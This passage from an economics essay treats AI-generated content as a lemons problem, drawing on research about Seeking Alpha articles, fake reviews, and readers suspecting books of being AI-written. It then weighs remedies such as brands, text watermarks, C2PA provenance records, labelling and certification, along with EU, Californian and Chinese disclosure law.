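Investment research looks like a better candidate for a lemons problem, because readers often cannot judge an analysis until well after acting on it. Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish articles about stocks, is also a rare example of a market where AI-written work spread and then mostly disappeared. *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a study of about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles by Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou. After ChatGPT's release, the share of articles with detected AI text rose from 1.6 percent to 13.5 percent. In 2023 the site began treating AI use as plagiarism, and the share dropped steeply. Authors who adopted AI had been publishing 33.1 percent more articles than those who did not, and that lead also reversed.

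In the study, trading volume in a stock was 15.6 percent higher in the ten minutes after a human-written article appeared than in the ten minutes before, and 8.0 percent higher after an AI-written one. AI articles also drew fewer comments, and editors were less likely to feature them. Investors evidently did not treat every article as average in quality, although they may have been reacting to thin analysis without suspecting that AI wrote it. Among the AI articles, those by contributors with at least 18 months on the site moved the market more than those by people who had joined just after ChatGPT came out.

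The site as a whole did not deteriorate the way the lemons model predicts. At the peak of AI use, the share of firms that received any coverage rose from about 40 percent to 47 percent, mostly because authors began writing about small companies that had no coverage. Even a mediocre article about such a company did not draw readers away from other articles about it, because there were none. These companies' stocks became easier to trade, and their prices reflected news faster.

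The AI articles may not have been mediocre. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2025), Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues found that a very bullish AI article on Seeking Alpha preceded a return about 0.35 percentage points higher over the following week, whereas the tone of other articles did not predict returns. This could be because traders paid too little attention to AI articles at first and the information reached prices later, in which case readers were discounting useful work.

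Hirshleifer and colleagues ran the same tests on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum where anyone can post without prior review. AI posts tended to follow bursts of buying by small investors. In the week after one appeared, the odds of an extreme, lottery-like jump in the stock's price were 44 percent higher than usual. The same tools were thus associated with better information on Seeking Alpha and speculation on WallStreetBets. Seeking Alpha pays its authors and has more than 60 editors who read every submission, but its readers are also wealthier and more experienced, so editing may not explain the whole difference. The contrast suggests that AI-written posts are not necessarily lemons.

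### When the reviews are the lemons

Reviews help buyers judge quality they cannot see, which makes them an example of what Akerlof called counteracting institutions. A shopper who cannot judge a kettle from a photograph can read what 200 owners thought of it. If AI fills the reviews with invented praise, the kettle market acquires a lemons problem, even though AI had no part in making the kettles. Unlike a bad novel, which mostly hurts its own reader, fake reviews can do damage in thousands of unrelated markets.

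The amount of AI text in reviews appears modest so far. *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* reports an estimate by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. Some of these reviews are fakes by sellers praising their own goods, but others come from real customers who wanted help with the wording.

Readers seem to like AI-generated reviews less. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, examined restaurant reviews on Yelp and product reviews on Amazon and found that perceived quality was significantly lower for reviews in which a detector found AI-generated text. They found the same pattern when they compared each reviewer's work before and after a change in that person's AI use. The drop came from reviewers without an expert badge. A badge apparently reassures readers enough to offset what they dislike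 about AI-generated reviews.

The best evidence of the effect on the goods themselves concerns fake reviews in general, whether people or AI wrote them. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) distinguish two harms on Amazon: misinformation, when false reviews lead people to buy a bad product, and mistrust, when people pass over a good product because they doubt its true reviews. They measured misinformation by observing which products' sellers were buying reviews, and mistrust through a survey experiment that gave shoppers an incentive to state their real beliefs about how common fakes are. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, shoppers repeatedly fell for products with fake reviews and suspected those with honest ones.

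The researchers put these measurements into a model of demand and compared the market with and without fake reviews. The fakes made shoppers worse off and moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones. Most of the loss to shoppers came from misinformation. Mistrust also led to bad choices, but price competition largely made up for them, because sellers whose high ratings no longer persuade shoppers have to compete on price. Lower prices help shoppers but leave honest sellers with less money for the same product, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to Akerlof's mechanism.

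### Suspicion

Readers may be starting to doubt books in the same way. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to find those that accused the book of being AI-written. It flagged 38, or 4.4 percent, although two of these did not actually make that claim. The rate for books about generative AI was 35.1 percent, but that was 13 of 37 reviews, all about three titles. Gardening came next at 5.7 percent. Reviewers there complained that some authors did not seem to exist and that a figure in a colouring book had leaves growing out of its head.

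These rates overstate how often ordinary readers think about AI, because Dibia chose the harshest and most prominent criticism. The accusations also do not appear to hurt a book much. Bestsellers that attracted them ranked no worse than the others, and the most accused book kept an average of 4.1 stars. However, the comparison cannot rule out damage to less successful titles, because a book whose sales had been badly hurt by suspicion would not be on a bestseller list.

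Sales data do not establish whether doubt is costing honest authors money. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book without AI text fell towards the level of AI books. This could be because readers increasingly lumped the two together, but dilution would have the same effect. Reimers and Waldfogel, who looked at all kinds of books and counted ratings instead of revenue, found that human-written books attracted about as much interest in 2025 as before, and that the gap narrowed because AI books improved. If readers had discounted all new books, interest in the human-written ones should have fallen in these data too.

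Some honest authors are certainly under suspicion. Two of the accusations that Dibia found concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no evidence, and others pointed only to shallow or formulaic prose, which people have always been able to write unaided. Reviewers were also quicker to suspect AI in books about AI. When they complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13 percent also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4 percent if it was about history, gardening or self-help.

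## Brands, labels, watermarks and provenance records as remedies

Authors whom reviewers wrongly accuse of using AI can deny it, but so can authors who did use AI. A denial costs neither group anything, so it fails Spence's cost test. In the earlier example, sound articles cost 6 to produce and worthless ones 0.1. Suppose readers trust a mark completely, so marked articles sell for 10 and unmarked ones for 1. A sound producer earns 4 before paying for the mark, so the mark must cost that producer at most 4. An imitator earns 0.9 without the mark and 9.9 with it, so the mark must cost the imitator at least 9 to deter imitation.

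A flat fee for using a mark is a poor way to deter imitators, because publishers can spread it over many readers. If a mark costs 300 per article, an honest writer with 50 readers pays 6 per reader and has to give up, while an imitator with 10,000 readers pays 0.03. Penalties for false marks work better because honest producers never pay them. If an inspector catches one false mark in ten, a penalty of 90 per sale deters an imitator as much as a fee of 9 per sale would.

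### Brands

A brand discourages a publisher from selling bad articles because readers who notice may stop buying. A trusted publisher earns 4 on a sound article and could earn 9.9 by selling a worthless one under the same name, a gain of 5.9. If readers notice and leave, the publisher loses the 4 it would have earned on each later sale, so cheating is unprofitable if it loses the publisher at least two sales. If readers notice only one bad article in ten, about 15 future sales must be at stake to make cheating unprofitable.

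Akerlof lists brands among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, but a brand helps only if readers still trust it when fakes are widespread. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025) with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers were randomly assigned one of two picture quizzes. Those who had to identify the AI-generated pictures in three pairs got only 28 percent of the answers right. Readers in the control group, who had to identify the countries where the pictures were taken, got 88 percent right.

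The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, though only slightly. Trust in the paper fell by about 0.02 from 2.9, on a scale that ends at 3. Yet these readers visited the paper's site 2.5 percent more often than the control group over the next three days. After five months, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

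Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose the source with the least error. AI fakes add error to every source, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out. Suppose a good newspaper starts with an error of 1 and its rival with 2, and fakes add 0.5 to the newspaper's error and 2 to the rival's. The newspaper's error rises to 1.5, but its lead over the rival grows from 1 to 2.5. Readers can therefore use the newspaper more even though they trust it less.

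This is good news for established newspapers, but it may not apply much beyond them. Subscribers made up 94 percent of the participants, so the experiment mostly measured whether people who already trusted a paper would stay with it. The least active readers did not visit more often, and the quiz did not change what people said they would pay. The extra visits faded within three weeks. In a February 2026 survey of a different sample, the quiz had no detectable effect on worry or trust, perhaps because readers by then knew how good the fakes were.

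A larger trial ran in September 2025. According to its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), about 150,000 subscribers were to receive an article on spotting fake videos, an ordinary article or no email. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

Suspicion can still hurt a reputable outlet. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults an article from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, with either a news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2 percent said it was AI-generated, slightly more than the 45.8 percent who said this about the unlabelled AI image. Adding the photographer's credit, which anyone could type under a picture, lowered the share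 who said this about the photograph only to 42.9 percent.

In a study by Adena and colleagues, people who thought an image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the online outlet's newsletter, even when the image was a real photograph. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect the image. Average sign-ups barely differed between the real and AI images.

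### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical bias in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from candidates with different probabilities. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves, then slightly raises the probability of every green token. Because the split changes with the preceding token, the software does not favour the same words throughout, and readers normally do not notice the bias.

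To check a text, someone with the key recreates the splits and counts the green tokens. About half the tokens in unmarked writing should be green. In a passage of 200 tokens, that means 100, give or take about 7. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million passages. In a passage of only 20 tokens, the same proportion (14 or more green tokens) would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, far too often to justify an accusation. Watermarks are therefore least useful for short texts such as product reviews. They are also weak where the wording is nearly fixed, as in a legal quotation, because the software can rarely substitute a green token for a red one.

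A positive watermark test shows that a text probably came from a system that uses the key being tested, but the text may still be accurate. Text that tests negative could also be AI-generated, because some AI systems add no watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a study for Microsoft, warns that text watermarks may be too fragile for many uses and that all are vulnerable to deliberate attack.

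A watermark also reverses the cost test. It identifies AI text, so the signal of a human author would be its absence, and the test would measure how much an imitator must spend to avoid the watermark. If that cost is close to zero instead of 9, the absence of a watermark gives readers little reason to pay more.

### Provenance records

With a provenance record, producers attach evidence of origin to their own work. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. For a news photograph, it works roughly like this:

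1. The camera records how and when it took the picture. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the picture does.
2. The camera signs the record and the hash with a private key. A certificate from an approved authority links that key to the signer.
3. If someone crops or retouches the picture, the editing software adds its own signed entry.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted signers. If anyone has altered the picture or the record without signing for the change, the check fails.

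A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Young and colleagues stress that it does not prove the content is true. A camera can sign a genuine photograph of a staged protest, and a dishonest publisher can sign a report full of invented statistics. Readers have to decide whether they trust the signer, so the record is most useful to publishers with a reputation, because it protects them from impersonation. It also does little for most writing, because the standard covers text only in formats that can hold the record, such as PDFs and Office documents.

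Young and colleagues conclude that no method is foolproof. They are particularly concerned about "reversal" attacks, which make a genuine picture look synthetic or a synthetic one look genuine. They get the most reliable results by combining a provenance record signed by a secure online service with a hidden watermark in the picture. The watermark carries a reference number that lets software find the record again if the file loses it. Records signed on an offline camera are less secure unless the camera has special hardware to protect the signing key. They expect even the best combination to fail against a state-backed attacker.

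Google's Pixel 10 phone and recent Leica and Canon cameras support the standard, but social media platforms often fail to label AI content. In its first audit in October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

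Some of these failures come from incompatible systems. Meta's image generator did not appear to add C2PA records, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. It uses a different tag, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, the press industry's standards body. TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), which may help. These failures occurred even though Indicator did not try to hide its use of AI.

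### Why sellers don't label AI work

In economic theory, sellers disclose their quality voluntarily if buyers can verify what they disclose. The best seller discloses to avoid getting only the average price. The second-best seller is then the best of those that haven't disclosed, so it discloses too, and this continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. This process fails for AI labels because audiences count the label against a work even when the work is good.

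Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The Transparency Dilemma*, and in every one, people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that AI had helped with grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Softer wording, such as a note that a person had reviewed the output, did not prevent the drop. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

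A creator's decision to hide AI use therefore depends on the risk of exposure. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models this with one discount for labelled work and a further discount for a creator whom the platform catches hiding AI use. Suppose viewers value undetected AI work at its full quality, labelled work at 80 percent, and work whose creator was caught at 40 percent. The creator then does better by staying silent unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three. People who sell undisclosed AI novels on Amazon probably face a much lower chance.

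Labelling only some AI content can also make unlabelled content seem more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. The labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unlabelled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

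The effect on any one picture is small, but platforms that miss a third or more of AI images let many fakes benefit from it. Labels may do less damage to general trust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made the labelled content seem less accurate but did not increase people's general distrust.

Better enforcement would not solve a more basic problem, which is that readers can take a label about origin as a sign of inaccuracy. In the experiments with 11,044 people, labels on images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims even when the claims were true. In the earlier example, a producer who used AI to write and check sound articles at a cost of 2 instead of 6 would lose sales by disclosing it, while someone who wrote bad articles by hand would have no AI use to disclose.

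### Certifying human or verified work

The alternative is to mark the good work, for example with a "human-made" badge, which could appeal to buyers who care about origin for its own sake. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit pictures they like to human artists, regardless of who or what made them, but it has no data on whether they would pay more for a reliable badge. A badge that relies on the author's word is not a credible signal, because an imitator can make the same claim just as easily. The certifier would have to inspect drafts or penalize false claims, and even then human authorship would not guarantee accuracy.

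A certificate that someone has checked the content comes closer to what the reader of a market report wants. Suppose a check costs the producer 3 per expected reader. A sound producer still earns 1 after paying it. An imitator who passes gains 9 before the fee, so applying pays only if the checker passes more than a third of worthless articles. The checker can therefore make quite a few mistakes and still deter imitators, provided the fee is high enough relative to the size of the audience.

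In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested an imperfect quality mark in an artificial lemons market for AI tools rather than content. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about loan applications, possible skin cancers and suspicious hotel reviews. For each one, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI tools. The good tools were right about 90 percent of the time and the lemons 15 percent. The mark was an accuracy score for each tool, shown to some participants, but a third of the lemons also had a high score.

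| Lemons among ten tools | Tools with a high score | Good tools among those | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The score helped people choose better tools, though it did not make them use AI more often. It helped less as lemons became more common, partly because a high score was then a less reliable sign of quality. With nine lemons, three of the four high-scoring tools were bad. Participants who could also see the quality of each tool's training data could identify the one good tool with certainty, yet they still made 42 percent of the decisions themselves. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it could not show whether good sellers leave the market.

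Suppose all 75 sound articles in a market carry a mark, along with a third of the worthless ones. If there are 25 worthless articles, 90 percent of marked articles are sound and a reader will pay up to 9.10 for one. If there are 400, only 36 percent are sound and the reader will pay up to 4.24, which is less than a sound article costs to produce. A mark can therefore stop working as the number of worthless articles grows, even if the certifier still rejects the same share of them.

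### What the law requires

Governments have mostly chosen to require marks on AI output. The European Union does so in Article 50 of its AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, extended the deadline for older AI systems by four months (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That extension ended on 2 December 2026. Young and colleagues describe California's requirements as of January 2026, and Pawelczyk and colleagues summarise China's.

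| Place | Start | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| China | September 2025 | AI-generated text, audio, images and video must carry a visible label and hidden metadata |
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Providers of new AI systems must mark output so that software can detect it; publishers must disclose deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest |
| EU | 2 December 2026 | The marking duty also covers systems already on the market before 2 August |
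| California | August 2026 | AI providers must add a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and supply a public detection tool |
| California | January 2027 | Large platforms must detect, keep and display provenance data |
| California | January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders must offer users the option of adding provenance data |

The European fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher, so failing to disclose AI use is now riskier for a large company. But the duty to label text visibly has a large exception, as the privacy-software company Usercentrics notes, for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication. This makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that someone takes responsibility. But readers cannot see how careful the review was, so a missing label could mean that the reviewer edited the text thoroughly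 or only glanced at it.

California law calls for disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues think current technology cannot achieve this. They also fear that California's rule for platforms could lead platforms to display old-style photo metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed records. China punishes people who remove labels and people who label human work as AI-generated. The second offence matters because people can exploit the liar's dividend by labelling real evidence as AI-generated.

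### Privacy and gatekeepers

A mark that is hard to fake usually requires someone to identify the producer, and some honest producers need to stay anonymous. A bystander who films police violence may not want a certificate that leads back to her phone. Microsoft has released prototype software that lets people verify a file without learning who signed it. But anonymity makes it harder to punish a signer who lies, and a signature is worth trusting because of the threat of punishment. A newspaper could avoid this problem by checking the footage privately and signing it under its own name, but this again favours people with access to an established brand.

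Someone must also decide which certificates count. C2PA runs a programme that approves products and certificate authorities. Meta and TikTok help steer the coalition and also decide what billions of people see. Akerlof warned that this kind of concentrated power could grow around counteracting institutions. An open standard and a public register of approved products limit the danger, since rivals can build their own tools and see who has approval, but a small publisher missing from the lists could still lose readers without having published anything false.

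Young and colleagues warn that people may dismiss genuine media because it has no provenance record. Most existing photographs have none, and many people will keep using older phones for years.
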